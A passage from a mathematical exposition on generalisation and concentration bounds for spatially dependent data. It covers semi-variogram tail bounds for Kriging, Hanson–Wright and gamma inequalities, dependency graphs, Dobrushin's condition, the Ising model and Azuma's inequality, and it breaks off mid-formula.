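From here on, Σ is the N × N covariance matrix of the training values. If X is Gaussian, one can write X = Σ^(1/2)Z, where the entries of Z are independent standard normal variables. Then

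XᵀRX = Zᵀ(Σ^(1/2)RΣ^(1/2))Z.

The matrix in brackets is symmetric, so a rotation makes it diagonal. Rotating Z gives another vector W of independent standard normals, and therefore

γ̂(h) = Σₖ wₖWₖ².

Each Wₖ² has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The weights wₖ are the eigenvalues of Σ^(1/2)RΣ^(1/2), or equivalently of RΣ. They are nonnegative because γ̂(h) is an average of squares. The expectation of γ̂(h) is the sum of the weights, which equals γ(h), and its variance is twice the sum of their squares.

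Siviero and colleagues state that all N_h weights are strictly positive, but at most N − 1 are, because L maps a constant vector to zero, while N_h can be several times N. The extra weights are zero and do not affect the rest of the argument.

### The two regimes

Let v = Σwₖ² and let b be the largest weight. The tail bound starts from Markov's inequality, as Hoeffding's does. For 0 < λ < 1/(2b),

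P( γ̂(h) − γ(h) ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−λt) · E[ exp( λ Σ wₖ(Wₖ² − 1) ) ].

The expectation is now a product, because the Wₖ are independent. A chi-square variable satisfies E[exp(λwW²)] = (1 − 2λw)^(−1/2), so the logarithm of each factor is

−½ log(1 − 2λwₖ) − λwₖ ≤ λ²wₖ²/(1 − 2λwₖ) ≤ λ²wₖ²/(1 − 2λb).

Adding these up and choosing λ = t/(2(v + bt)) gives

P( γ̂(h) − γ(h) ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −t²/(4(v + bt)) ).

When t is below v/b, v dominates the denominator and the bound is at most exp(−t²/(8v)). Above v/b, it is at most exp(−t/(8b)). The bound therefore falls like a normal tail for small errors and like an exponential tail for large ones, where a single term with the largest weight can produce most of the error. For the lower tail, the bound is exp(−t²/(4v)) for every t, because a sum of squares cannot fall far below its mean. This matches the lower-tail bound in the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science*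 (2026).

To bring in N, one needs an upper limit on b. Let φ be the largest eigenvalue of Σ, and suppose that q different displacements have length h. No site then has more than q others at that distance, so the largest eigenvalue of L is at most 2q. The count above gives N_h ≥ qN(1 − h²)/2. Hence

b ≤ 2qφ/N_h ≤ 4φ/(N(1 − h²)).

Siviero and colleagues treat the largest eigenvalue of L as bounded because each grid is finite. But q has no upper limit as the grid grows. For example, twelve displacements, including (5, 0) and (3, 4), are five grid steps long, and sixteen are √65 steps long. The proof still works because q cancels.

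Finally, v ≤ b Σwₖ = bγ(h). Putting the pieces together,

P( |γ̂(h) − γ(h)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −N(1 − h²)t² / (16φ(γ(h) + t)) ).

For fixed φ and γ(h), this bound has the form exp(−cNt²) for t below γ(h) and exp(−cNt) for t above it. It depends on the sample size through N/φ, as Verzelen's bound does. Siviero and colleagues hold φ fixed in the final version of their paper, although φ usually grows as the grid gets finer over the same region.

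Multiplying the largest eigenvalues of L and Σ can greatly overestimate the largest eigenvalue of LΣ. For a distance of one pixel in the million-pixel image with r = 20, the two eigenvalues are about 8 and 2,513, so their product is about 20,000, but the largest eigenvalue of LΣ is only about 2.4. The gap arises because the largest eigenvalue of L corresponds to a checkerboard pattern, while that of Σ corresponds to a broad, smooth pattern that L almost cancels. For short distances, the semi-variogram estimate is therefore much more precise than the general bound implies. *Semi-parametric estimation of the variogram of a Gaussian process with stationary increments* (2018) avoids the product by using the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the differences.

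### Two steps in the published proof

The appendix of the Kriging paper proves the tail bound differently, and two of its steps are wrong.

For the lower tail, Siviero and colleagues calculate the variance of γ̂(h) as 2γ(h)²/N_h by adding the variances of the squared differences as if the squares were uncorrelated. For jointly Gaussian differences, the covariance of two squares is twice the square of the covariance of the differences. The omitted terms are therefore never negative, and the formula understates the variance.

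The formula fails even when the field's values are independent, because neighbouring pairs share a site. At a distance of one grid step, each site away from the border belongs to four pairs. If the values have variance 1, the true variance of the estimate is about 2.5/N, but the formula gives 0.5/N.

The conclusion that the variance is of order 1/N nevertheless survives under their eigenvalue assumption, since

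Var(γ̂(h)) = 2v ≤ 2bγ(h) ≤ 8φγ(h)/(N(1 − h²)).

The constant now depends on φ, not only on the cut-off as stated in the paper. The same reasoning applies to the estimate of c(0), for which b is at most φ/N. For the million-pixel image, the resulting bound guarantees an estimate as precise as one from about 400 independent values, compared with 1,600 by direct calculation.

The appendix's other mistake is to bound the upper tail by exp(−C₁Nt) for every t > 0, which cannot hold for small t. By the central limit theorem, the estimate exceeds its mean by more than one standard deviation about 16% of the time in a large sample. One standard deviation is of order 1/√N, so the stated bound at that point is of order exp(−C√N), which tends to zero. *On the Non-asymptotic and Sharp Lower Tail Bounds of Random Variables* (2018) proves lower bounds on the tails of gamma variables that match the known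 upper bounds, so a sharper proof couldn't establish the linear form.

This mistake also does little harm. In the next step of the proof, Siviero and colleagues restrict t to small values and replace the linear exponent with a quadratic one, which they should have had for small t anyway. The error bound for the covariance curve therefore needs only different constants.

### Gamma inequalities and Hanson–Wright

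The linear tail came from an inequality for gamma variables. A weight w times a chi-square variable has a *gamma distribution* with shape ½ and rate 1/(2w). Janson (2017), in *Tail bounds for sums of geometric and exponential variables*, bounded sums of exponential variables with unequal rates, and Wang and Ma (2022), in *Tail bounds for sum of gamma variables and related inferences*, obtained similar results for gamma variables. For the semi-variogram, such a bound reads

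P( γ̂(h) ≥ γ(h) + t ) ≤ exp( −(γ(h)/(2b)) · (x − log(1 + x)) ), with x = t/γ(h).

The expression x − log(1 + x) is close to x for large x and to x²/2 for small x. Siviero and colleagues dropped the logarithm, which removes the quadratic behaviour at small x.

The *Hanson–Wright inequality* keeps both regimes explicit. Rudelson and Vershynin (2013), in *Hanson-Wright inequality and sub-gaussian concentration*, prove it for ZᵀAZ, where the entries of Z are independent, have mean zero and are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of some normal variable. The bound is

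P( |ZᵀAZ − E[ZᵀAZ]| > t ) ≤ 2 exp( −κ min( t²/v, t/b ) ),

where v is the sum of the squared entries of A, b is its operator norm, and κ depends on how heavy the tails are. For a symmetric A, v is the sum of the squared eigenvalues and b is the largest absolute eigenvalue. The proof separates the squares Zᵢ² from the products ZᵢZⱼ. The squares are independent of one another. For the products, Rudelson and Vershynin replace the variables with normal ones and then rotate, which leads back to chi-squares. *An Elementary Proof of the Hanson-Wright Inequality* (2025) shortens the treatment of the products by adding one variable at a time.

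The gamma inequality uses only the mean and the largest weight. When the weights are equal, v = bγ(h) and this does not weaken the bound. Otherwise its exponent for small errors is too small by a factor of v/(bγ(h)), and Janson points out the corresponding weakness in his own bounds. For large errors its exponent is close to t/(2b), the correct rate. Li and Tkocz (2021), in *Tail bounds for sums of independent two-sided exponential random variables*, prove a matching lower bound for gamma variables, so the far tail of the sum behaves like that of its most heavily weighted term.

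The constants matter in small samples. For normal variables, the central limit theorem implies that κ can't exceed 0.25 in the quadratic regime. *Refining Concentration Bounds for Gaussian Quadratic Chaos with Applications* (Moshksar, 2024) raises the proven value of κ from 0.125 to 0.1457 for any symmetric matrix, and to about 0.152 when no eigenvalue is negative. Another option is the Laurent–Massart inequality, which keeps the two terms separate. With probability at least 1 − exp(−u), the upward error is at most 2√(vu) + 2bu.

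Suppose the weights add up to 1, so the estimate has mean 1. The table gives the upward error that the estimate exceeds with probability 1%, followed by the limit each inequality guarantees at that level. The first column has 1,000 equal weights of 0.001. The second has one weight of 0.05 and 950 of 0.001. The third splits each weight from the second into 100 equal parts, as if the map were 100 times larger but had the same uneven spectrum.

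| | Equal weights | One large weight | Same unevenness, larger map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights v | 0.001 | 0.00345 | 0.0000345 |
| Largest weight b | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Actual error | 0.107 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Laurent–Massart | 0.145 | 0.71 | 0.030 |
| Hanson–Wright, κ = 0.152 | 0.174 | 1.51 | 0.032 |
| Gamma inequality | 0.142 | 1.29 | 0.099 |

A single weight with 5% of the total nearly triples the actual error. It also moves the change of regime to v/b = 0.069, so the guaranteed errors in the second column are all in the linear regime. The gamma inequality does better than Hanson–Wright in that regime because its constant is larger. On the larger map the errors are well inside the quadratic regime, where the Hanson–Wright limit is a third of the gamma limit.

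The inequalities also differ in which estimates they cover. For h > 0, ĉ(h) is also a quadratic form, but its weights have both signs because two values can have a negative product. The gamma inequality needs non-negative weights, so it does not apply directly. Siviero and colleagues therefore write ĉ(h) as ĉₕ(0) − γ̂(h) and bound the two parts separately. Here ĉₕ(0) is an average of the squared values in which each site counts once for every site at distance h from it.

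That split is unnecessary. Moshksar found that a published proof of the bound exp(−t²/(4(v + bt))) uses an inequality that fails for negative eigenvalues. *Multivariate conditional randomisation tests with unknown covariate parameters* (2025) uses a version of the inequality with the absolute value in the denominator, which holds for both signs, and obtains the Laurent–Massart form for both tails. This result applies directly to ĉ(h).

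### From one distance to the whole curve

The Kriging rule needs the covariance at many distances at once. A grid with √N sites along each side has at most √N(√N + 1)/2 ≤ N different distances. Siviero and colleagues bound two estimates at each distance, with two tails each, so the union bound multiplies the failure probability for a single tail by at most 4N. Setting 4N exp(−CNt²) equal to δ gives

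t = √( log(4N/δ)/(CN) ).

Covering every distance on the grid thus costs only a logarithm. With the constants derived above, the error of ĉ at all grid distances below h₁ is at most

16 √( φc(0) log(4N/δ) / ((1 − h₁²)N) ),

provided N is large enough for the quadratic regime to apply. This is the source of the theorem's condition that N be at least a constant times log(4N/δ).

The smoothness term comes from using the estimate at the nearest grid distance for distances that do not occur on the grid. Every multiple of the grid spacing occurs as a distance, so the nearest one is at most half a step away. If the slope of c is at most D, the added error is at most D/(2(√N − 1)), half the amount in the paper. This error shrinks like 1/√N, slightly faster than the random error. If c also has a bounded second derivative, linear interpolation between neighbouring grid distances would reduce it to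 order 1/N.

The constants are still too large. For independent values with variance 1 on a 17 × 17 grid, a cut-off of 0.5 and 95% confidence, the formula bounds the error by 3.4, which is useless for a curve that never exceeds 1. Applying the two-sided inequality directly to ĉ(h), with the exact sum of squared weights, reduces the bound to about 0.45, so most of the loss comes from the split and the crude bound on v.

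The published simulations do little to test the bound. Siviero and colleagues plotted covariance estimates from 9 × 9 grids for seven covariance models. The estimates were accurate for the three models whose covariance reaches zero at a finite distance, and less accurate for the Gaussian and Matérn models, whose covariance never reaches zero. But by their figures, the covariance in the first group reached zero at 0.122 of the side of the square, just under the grid spacing of 0.125. The training values were therefore independent, so the method only had to estimate a variance and covariances equal to zero.

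### Fields that are not Gaussian

If the field is not Gaussian, multiplying X by Σ^(−1/2) still makes the entries uncorrelated, but they need not be independent, so the reduction to independent terms fails. The variance of ĉ(h) is also no longer a function of the covariances alone. For a Gaussian field, the covariance between XᵢXⱼ and XₖXₗ is CᵢₖCⱼₗ + CᵢₗCⱼₖ, where Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between Xᵢ and Xⱼ. Other fields have an additional fourth-order term, which the covariance function does not determine.

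The same eigenvalue bounds apply when X = BZ and the entries of Z are independent and sub-Gaussian, with a constant that depends on the tails of Z. This follows from applying the Hanson–Wright inequality to XᵀRX = Zᵀ(BᵀRB)Z. The result covers moving averages of sub-Gaussian noise.

Covariance estimates can fail to concentrate even when every weighted sum of the values is sub-Gaussian, which is the assumption in *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors* (2011). Suppose we multiply a Gaussian field by a single random factor S, where S² is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The new field is stationary, keeps the same covariance function, and satisfies this assumption. But the estimate from one large map is close to either half or one and a half times the true covariance function, and we cannot tell which from that map, however much data it contains. The example also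 shows that the 2011 upper-tail result cannot be equivalent to Rudelson and Vershynin's result for deviations from the mean, although they describe the two as equivalent.

Kriging would still work in this example, because a factor common to all the covariances cancels from the weights Σ̂⁻¹ĉₛ. A factor that varied slowly across the map would not cancel.

Heavy-tailed noise causes a different problem because, as *Sparse Hanson-Wright Inequalities with Applications* (2024) notes, the standard inequality is limited to sub-Gaussian vectors. The squares of heavier-tailed noise may have no finite exponential moments, in which case the Markov argument gives no bound. For independent variables of this kind, Li and Tkocz describe the "single big jump" principle, under which a very large sum is almost always due to one very large term. A single extreme rainfall reading could then dominate the estimated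 covariance at every distance.

If the variance of ĉ(h) is still at most A/N for some constant A, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the failure probability at one distance by A/(Nt²). A union bound over N distances gives A/t², which does not shrink as the map grows. Using only the roughly √N distances along one side of the grid reduces this to A/(√N t²), so the guaranteed error falls like N^(−1/4) instead of √(log N/N). To relax the tail assumptions, Siviero and colleagues suggest *median-of-means* estimation, which splits the data into groups and takes the median of the group averages. They leave its extension to Kriging for future work.

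## Limiting total dependence: dependency graphs and Dobrushin's condition

Thinning works only if dependence fades with distance, and the Kriging bounds assume that one covariance function applies to the whole map. Some spatial data have neither property. Influenza counts in two distant cities can rise together because of a busy air route, while two nearby villages separated by a mountain range hardly affect each other. Soil samples from opposite ends of a region share a measurement error if a laboratory analysed them in the same batch.

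Hoeffding's argument works without distances or stationarity, provided one can bound the expected exponential of the total loss. One can do this if each observation depends on only a few others, or if all the others together influence it only weakly. When the distribution varies between sites, the resulting generalisation bounds still hold with the average expected loss over the sampled sites in place of R(f). In *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, Zhang and Amini (2022) argue that mixing coefficients are usually hard to estimate, but an analyst can often tell which observations might be dependent at all.

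### Dependency graphs

A *dependency graph* has one vertex for each observation. If no edge runs between two disjoint sets of vertices, the observations in one set must be independent of those in the other. For example, suppose the observations are tree counts in plots that may overlap, and counts in non-overlapping plots are independent. The graph then needs edges only between overlapping plots. A graph with every possible edge is always valid, but sparser graphs give better bounds.

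The condition has to cover sets of observations, not only pairs. Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, omit an edge whenever two observations are independent, but this condition is too weak for their theorems. If we toss ten fair coins and record, for each of the 1,023 non-empty subsets, whether the number of heads is odd, any two records are independent, so their graph would have no edges. But the probability that all 1,023 records are "even" is 1/1,024, because this happens only when every coin shows tails. Hoeffding's inequality for independent records would put that probability below 10⁻²²². The theorems hold when the condition covers sets.

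A set of vertices is independent if no edge joins any two of them, and the observations in such a set are then independent of one another. The *chromatic number* is the smallest number of independent sets needed to divide up the vertices. The *fractional chromatic number* χ_f allows the sets to overlap. Each set I_k gets a weight w_k, the weights of the sets containing any given vertex must add up to 1, and χ_f is the smallest possible total weight. For example, if five plots surround a lake and each depends only on its two neighbours, the chromatic number is 3. Each plot belongs to two of the five non-adjacent pairs, so each pair can get weight ½, which gives χ_f = 2.5.

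In 2004, Svante Janson proved that for N losses between 0 and 1,

P( |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²/χ_f).

This is Hoeffding's inequality with N/χ_f in place of N. *Concentration Inequalities in Locally Dependent Spaces* (2012) notes that Janson also proved Bernstein-type versions.

The proof splits the sample into independent groups. Let S_k be the sum of Lᵢ − E[Lᵢ] over the set I_k. Because the weights covering each observation add up to 1, the total deviation is Σ w_k S_k. For any positive p_k that add up to 1, the convexity of the exponential gives

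E[ exp(λ Σ w_k S_k) ] ≤ Σ p_k E[ exp(λ w_k S_k/p_k) ] ≤ Σ p_k exp( λ² w_k² |I_k| / (8p_k²) ).

The last step applies Hoeffding's lemma within each group, where the losses are independent. Choosing p_k proportional to w_k √|I_k| gives every term the same exponent, λ²(Σ w_k √|I_k|)²/8. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most λ²χ_f N/8, compared with λ²N/8 for independent data.

The earlier argument for averaging over every pixel of a thinned image used the same convexity step, but the smallest grid determined its result. Janson's choice of p_k reduces the guaranteed difference in that case from 0.49 to 0.41. No further improvement is possible in general, because the observations may consist of N/χ_f independent values, each repeated χ_f times.

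### An image with a fixed range of dependence

Suppose the dependency graph for an n × n image has edges only between pixels less than r apart, so that pixels farther apart are independent. As in the thinning argument, we can sort the pixels into r² shifted grids with spacing r, so that the pixels within each grid are mutually independent. This gives an effective sample size of n²/r², which matches Young's rate without the logarithms.

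A Gaussian field with spherical covariance satisfies the assumption exactly. For n = 1,000 and r = 20, the million pixels count as 2,500 independent ones in Janson's inequality. With a thousand candidate predictors and 95% confidence, risk and training error differ by at most 0.046, compared with 0.40 for the thinned sample with exponentially decaying dependence. The correlations around a pixel add up to πr²/5 in the spherical model, so the image is worth about 4,000 independent observations for estimating the field's mean, and Janson's inequality loses little by counting 2,500.

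Under the exponential model, by contrast, the dependency graph needs every possible edge, because a correlation of 10⁻²⁰ requires an edge just as one of 0.95 does. The effective sample size is therefore 1.

Ralaivola and colleagues note that computing χ_f is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all graphs. However, χ_f is at most one more than the largest number of edges at any vertex, which is easy to count. In the example, this bound gives 1,245 instead of 400, which reduces the effective sample size by a factor of about three.

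The graph must describe the dependence between losses, which can extend further than the dependence between pixels. If a classifier reads an 11 × 11 window around each pixel, the centres of two windows must differ by at least 30 pixels in some direction for the windows to be at least 20 pixels apart. This raises the number of groups from 400 to 900 and reduces the effective sample size to about 1,100. Zhang and Amini give a one-dimensional example in which each house price depends on conditions at nearby addresses. Even if those conditions are independent across addresses, the training examples are dependent because their neighbourhoods overlap.

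### Extensions to classes of predictors

Usunier, Amini and Gallinari extended the method in 2005 from a single average to Rademacher complexity. Their *fractional Rademacher complexity* 𝓡\* is a weighted total of the complexities within the independent groups. In Zhang and Amini's version, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2𝓡\* + √( χ_f log(1/δ) / (2N) ).

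The grouping is necessary because the proof swaps points with those of a second sample, which leaves the joint distribution unchanged only if the points are independent. For linear predictors with weight vectors of norm at most B and inputs of norm at most Γ, the fractional complexity is at most BΓ√(χ_f/N), so dependence again reduces the effective sample size from N to N/χ_f.

Ralaivola and colleagues did the same for *PAC-Bayes* bounds. These concern a randomised classifier, which draws a predictor from a distribution Q whenever it classifies a point. The analyst fixes a reference distribution P in advance but may choose Q after seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

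kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ (χ_f/N) [ KL(Q‖P) + log( (N + χ_f)/(δχ_f) ) ].

Here R̂(Q) and R(Q) are the average training error and risk under Q, KL is relative entropy, and kl is the relative entropy between two coin flips whose probabilities of heads are R̂(Q) and R(Q). Suppose that P is uniform over a thousand predictors and Q always picks the same one, so that KL(Q‖P) = log 1,000. If this predictor makes no training errors and N/χ_f = 2,500, its risk is at most 0.7% with 95% confidence. Janson's inequality and a union bound give a weaker limit of 4.6%, because the gap they allow between training error and risk doesn't shrink when the training error is low.

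*McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds* (2019) gives guarantees that lose more to dependence. They cover *uniformly stable* algorithms, for which removing one training observation changes the loss at any point by very little. The difference between such an algorithm's risk and its training error depends on the whole sample and need not split into a sum over groups of independent observations, so Zhang and Amini merge observations until the graph has no cycles. On a grid with edges only between adjacent pixels, they merge the pixels along each diagonal. For a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, the resulting inequality corresponds to about 375 independent observations. Janson's inequality gives 500,000 for the same graph, because the pixels can be split like the squares of a chessboard into two groups, each containing only independent observations.

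Both papers define risk on test data independent of the training sample, so their bounds apply to a new realisation, not to unobserved sites on the training map. In *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies*, Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024) let dependence decay with distance in the graph instead of requiring non-adjacent observations to be independent.

### Dobrushin's condition

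One can also allow every observation to depend on every other and limit the total strength of the dependence. The *influence* of observation j on observation i is

I(j→i) = max TV( law of zᵢ given zⱼ = u and the rest, law of zᵢ given zⱼ = v and the rest ),

where TV is the total variation distance. The maximum is over u, v and all values of the remaining observations. The *Dobrushin coefficient* a is the largest total influence on any one observation:

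a = maxᵢ Σⱼ I(j→i).

*Dobrushin's condition* is a < 1. Roland Dobrushin introduced it in 1968 to identify physical systems with only one equilibrium state.

The threshold of 1 limits how much of the map changes, on average, when one observation changes. Suppose each change directly causes at most *a* further changes on average. The expected total number of further changes is then at most *a* + *a*² + *a*³ + …, which, if *a* < 1, has the finite sum *a*/(1 − *a*).

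Chatterjee (2005), in *Concentration inequalities with exchangeable pairs*, turns this idea into a concentration inequality. The proof runs two copies of the field that initially differ at one site. At each step it picks a site at random and redraws the value there in both copies, given their other values, so that the new values agree as often as possible. When influences are symmetric, the expected number of disagreements shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − (1 − a)/N per step. The total over all steps is at most N/(1 − a), and for losses between 0 and 1 the result is

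P( |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−(1 − a)Nε²).

Compared with Hoeffding's inequality, the effective sample size is smaller by a factor of 2/(1 − a). The 2 comes from the proof, since it remains even when the data are independent (a = 0). With a = 0.5, a million observations and a thousand predictors, the guaranteed difference is 0.0046, only twice what Hoeffding's inequality gives for independent data.

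If influences are not symmetric, the proof also needs a limit on the total influence that each observation exerts on the others. *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2019) defines *a* by the influence each observation receives, as above, but its proofs also use the influence each observation exerts. The two totals are equal in the Ising model below.

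### What Dagan and colleagues prove for infinite classes

For a class of VC dimension d, Dagan and colleagues show that some learning algorithm has an excess risk of order log N · √(d/N), with a constant that depends on a. Ignoring constants, the extra log N over the usual √(d/N) has the same effect as dividing the sample size by about 190 when N is a million.

Their algorithm uses *sample compression*. It selects k training observations, with k of order d log N, and uses only these to build a predictor. This predictor does at least as well on the full sample as any predictor in the class. There are at most Nᵏ possible selections, so the union bound adds k log N, or about d(log N)², to the exponent. Once the k selected observations are fixed, the predictor no longer depends on the others, which still satisfy Dobrushin's condition with the same a. Fixing them changes the expected average loss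 by at most a multiple of k/((1 − a)N). The theorem does not cover every empirical risk minimiser.

To bound the gap for all predictors at once, Dagan and colleagues need a stronger condition. They replace the influence between i and j with the *log-influence*

¼ max log [ P(zᵢ, zⱼ) P(zᵢ′, zⱼ′) / (P(zᵢ′, zⱼ) P(zᵢ, zⱼ′)) ],

where all the other observations have the same values in each of the four probabilities. If the log-influences on each observation add up to less than ½, the largest gap is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/N), the same as for independent data up to a constant. This constant grows without limit as the total approaches ½.

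The threshold comes from the swapping argument, which uses random signs to indicate which points are swapped between two independent copies of the sample. Given the pooled data, these signs are dependent, with log-influences up to twice those in the data. The signs therefore satisfy Dobrushin's condition if the total log-influence in the data is below ½. Dagan and colleagues suspect that a total below 1 is enough, and the informal summary in their introduction uses 1, but their theorem requires a total below ½.

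These bounds can greatly improve on thinning when dependence is weak but fades slowly. In one of their examples, the interaction between two points of a sequence at distance k is proportional to 1/(k log²(k + 1)). The interactions have a finite sum, so they satisfy Dobrushin's condition if the constant of proportionality is small enough, but the β-mixing coefficient falls no faster than about 1/k. Up to constants and logarithms, a gap of ε requires d²/(δε⁴) observations under Mohri and Rostamizadeh's bound and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² under the new one. For d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, these expressions equal 20 million and about 1,300.

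### The Ising model on a grid

The *Ising model*, which comes from the physics of magnets, gives each site a label xᵢ of +1 or −1. On a square grid, the probability of a set of labels is proportional to

exp( β Σ xᵢxⱼ + Σ hᵢxᵢ ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of adjacent sites. Here β is the strength of the attraction between neighbours, not a mixing coefficient, and hᵢ is a preference of site i for one label, perhaps because of its soil or elevation.

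If the labels of the four neighbours of site i add up to s, then site i has label +1 with probability ½(1 + tanh(βs + hᵢ)). Flipping one neighbour changes s by 2. This has the greatest effect when the other three neighbours and hᵢ cancel out, and the probability then changes by

½( tanh(β) − tanh(−β) ) = tanh(β).

Dobrushin's condition therefore holds for any preferences if 4 tanh(β) < 1, that is, if β is below about 0.255. Without preferences, the largest influence is only ½ tanh(2β), because three labels of ±1 cannot sum to zero, and the limit on β rises to 0.275.

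Lars Onsager's exact solution of the model without preferences shows that correlations decay exponentially for every β up to about 0.441. The table compares this limit with the sufficient conditions above. The last column gives the correlation between adjacent labels when β is at the limit and there are no preferences.

| Result | Upper limit on β | Correlation between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee's bound for the average label | 0.063 | 0.06 |
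| Dagan and colleagues' bound for all predictors at once | 0.125 | 0.13 |
| Dobrushin's condition, 4 tanh(β) < 1 | 0.255 | 0.29 |
| Exponential decay of correlations | 0.441 | 0.71 |

Chatterjee gets the lowest limit by using a general estimate of the influences, 4β, instead of tanh(β), and says that it may not cover all cases of weak dependence. Dagan and colleagues' theorem requires 4β < ½, because the log-influence between neighbours is β.

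Where the condition holds, the bound is reasonably accurate. At β = 0.2, the total influence is 0.79, and the concentration inequality is as tight for a million sites as it would be for about 105,000 independent ones. The variance of the average label is what about 350,000 independent sites would give.

For β between 0.255 and 0.441, Dobrushin's condition fails in its simple form, although distant sites are nearly independent. At β = 0.43, correlations along a row fall by a factor of e about every 23 sites. Thinning suits such a field better. Above 0.441, the average label no longer concentrates around its mean. With no preference for either label, the two are equally likely at each site, but at β = 0.5 about 96% of the labels on a large map are the same. A classifier that always predicts +1 then has a risk of 50%, but its error on one such map is almost always close to either 4% or 96%.

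Most images are far from satisfying Dobrushin's condition. At the condition's limit, adjacent labels agree only about 64% of the time, much less often than adjacent pixels in a typical land-cover map. With exponential correlation and a range of r = 20 pixels, adjacent pixel values have a correlation of 0.95. Reducing this to 0.29 would require a range of 0.8 pixels.

Gaussian pixel values fail the condition even when they are weakly correlated. Like the definition of the coefficient φ, the definition of influence allows arbitrarily extreme values, so one site's influence on another is 1 whenever its value affects the other's conditional mean.

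### Estimating a model under strong dependence

Later work relaxes the limit on total influence but assumes a model of the dependence. *Learning Ising models from one or multiple samples* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2020) estimates the interactions in an Ising model from a single realisation. The interactions at each site may add up to any fixed number M, but the error bound grows exponentially with M. On a grid where only β is unknown, the paper's theorem gives an error in β of order √(log N/N), even when β is above 0.441.

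The proof fixes the labels at some of the sites so that the remaining labels are only weakly dependent. On a grid, for example, the labels on the white squares of a chessboard are independent given those on the black squares. The white squares therefore provide many independent examples of how a site's label depends on its neighbours, however strongly neighbouring labels tend to agree.

Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Estimation from Dependent Data*, add input features to the model. In the linear case, hᵢ = θᵀXᵢ, where Xᵢ contains d features of site i and θ is an unknown vector. A known matrix A gives the relative strengths of the interactions and is scaled so that its largest row sum of absolute values is 1. Dagan et al. maximise the *pseudo-likelihood*, the product of each label's probability given all the other labels. This amounts to a logistic regression with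 a weighted sum of the other labels as an extra input, and it avoids the full model's normalising constant, which is usually too hard to compute.

If the features vary enough in every direction, the squared error in θ and β together is at most of order

(d log N + log(1/δ)) / ‖A‖²,

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. On a square grid, each site has four interactions of strength ¼, so ‖A‖² is about N/4 and the squared error is of order d log N/N. If every site instead interacts equally with all the others, ‖A‖² is only about 1, and the bound doesn't shrink as the sample grows. *Regression from Dependent Observations* (2019) cites this case as one in which no method can estimate both parameters consistently, but adds that θ can still be recoverable when β is known.

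These results also require every combination of labels to be possible. *Learning Hard-Constrained Models with One Sample* (2023) studies models that forbid some combinations, such as colourings in which adjacent sites must differ. For colourings, estimation from one realisation can switch from computationally easy to impossible, depending on how the number of colours compares with the number of neighbours.

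Accurate parameter estimates do not restore a generalisation bound for arbitrary predictors. At β = 0.5, one large map is enough to estimate β precisely, but a classifier that always predicts +1 can still have an error of 4% on that map and 96% on the next.

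## Ordering the observations: conditional risk, online learning and PAC-Bayes bounds

In a strongly interacting Ising model, the training error of a classifier that always predicts +1 is a poor estimate of its risk, but a very good estimate of its expected error at each site given the labels already seen. Bounds on this conditional error require an order in which to reveal the observations, but no limit on the dependence between them.

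### The Azuma inequality

Put the N observations in some order, and call observations 1 to i − 1 the past of observation i. For a fixed predictor f with losses between 0 and 1, let

Dᵢ = Lᵢ − E[Lᵢ | past].

Given the past, the expected value of Dᵢ is zero. A sequence with this property is a *martingale difference sequence*. Hoeffding's proof used independence to split the expectation of a product into factors, and conditioning can do the same job. Once the past of the last observation is known, only D_N is still random, so

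E[ exp(λ(D₁ + … + D_N)) ] = E[ exp(λ(D₁ + … + D_{N−1})) · E[exp(λD_N) | past] ] ≤ exp(λ²/8) · E[ exp(λ(D₁ + … + D_{N−1})) ].

Repeating the step removes the differences one at a time and leaves exp(Nλ²/8), the same bound as for independent data. The result is the *Azuma inequality*,

P( |R̂(f) − R̄(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²), where R̄(f) = (1/N) Σᵢ E[Lᵢ | past].

With a thousand predictors, a million pixels and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 0.0023, the same bound as for independent pixels. But this bound applies to R̄(f), the average *conditional risk*, not to R(f).

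A single patch from Young's worst-case scene shows how the average conditional risk R̄(f) can differ from the risk R(f). The patch has 400 pixels with identical features and identical labels, so a classifier is right on all of them or wrong on all of them. Before the first pixel is seen, the expected loss is R(f). Afterwards, the conditional risk of each of the other 399 is L₁, so R̄(f) = (R(f) + 399L₁)/400. The training error is L₁, which differs from R̄(f) by at most 1/400. This is well within the gap of 0.068 that the Azuma inequality allows, but the inequality describes a patch that the analyst has already seen. If the classifier's risk on a new patch is ½, its training error is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the last 399 pixels add no information to the first.

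Zimin and Lampert (2015), in *Conditional Risk Minimization for Stochastic Processes*, call R(f) the *marginal risk* and argue that conditional risk is often the better target. For example, a self-driving car needs a pedestrian detector that works in the present conditions more than one that works well on average. Conditional risk is also harder to minimise, because it changes at every step and ordinary ERM targets the marginal risk. The Azuma inequality doesn't solve this problem because it covers only the average over steps already taken, not the risk at step N + 1. Zimin and Lampert estimate the risk of the next observation by averaging past losses, with more weight on those whose preceding observations resemble the most recent ones. Their guarantee again needs an assumption about dependence, namely that the sequence is stationary and β-mixing.

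### A claimed bound on marginal risk

A bound on R(f) with the full N and no assumption about dependence would make most other methods for spatial data unnecessary. Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, states several. According to the first, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in a class satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2√( 2(log Π(2N) + log(2/δ)) / N ),

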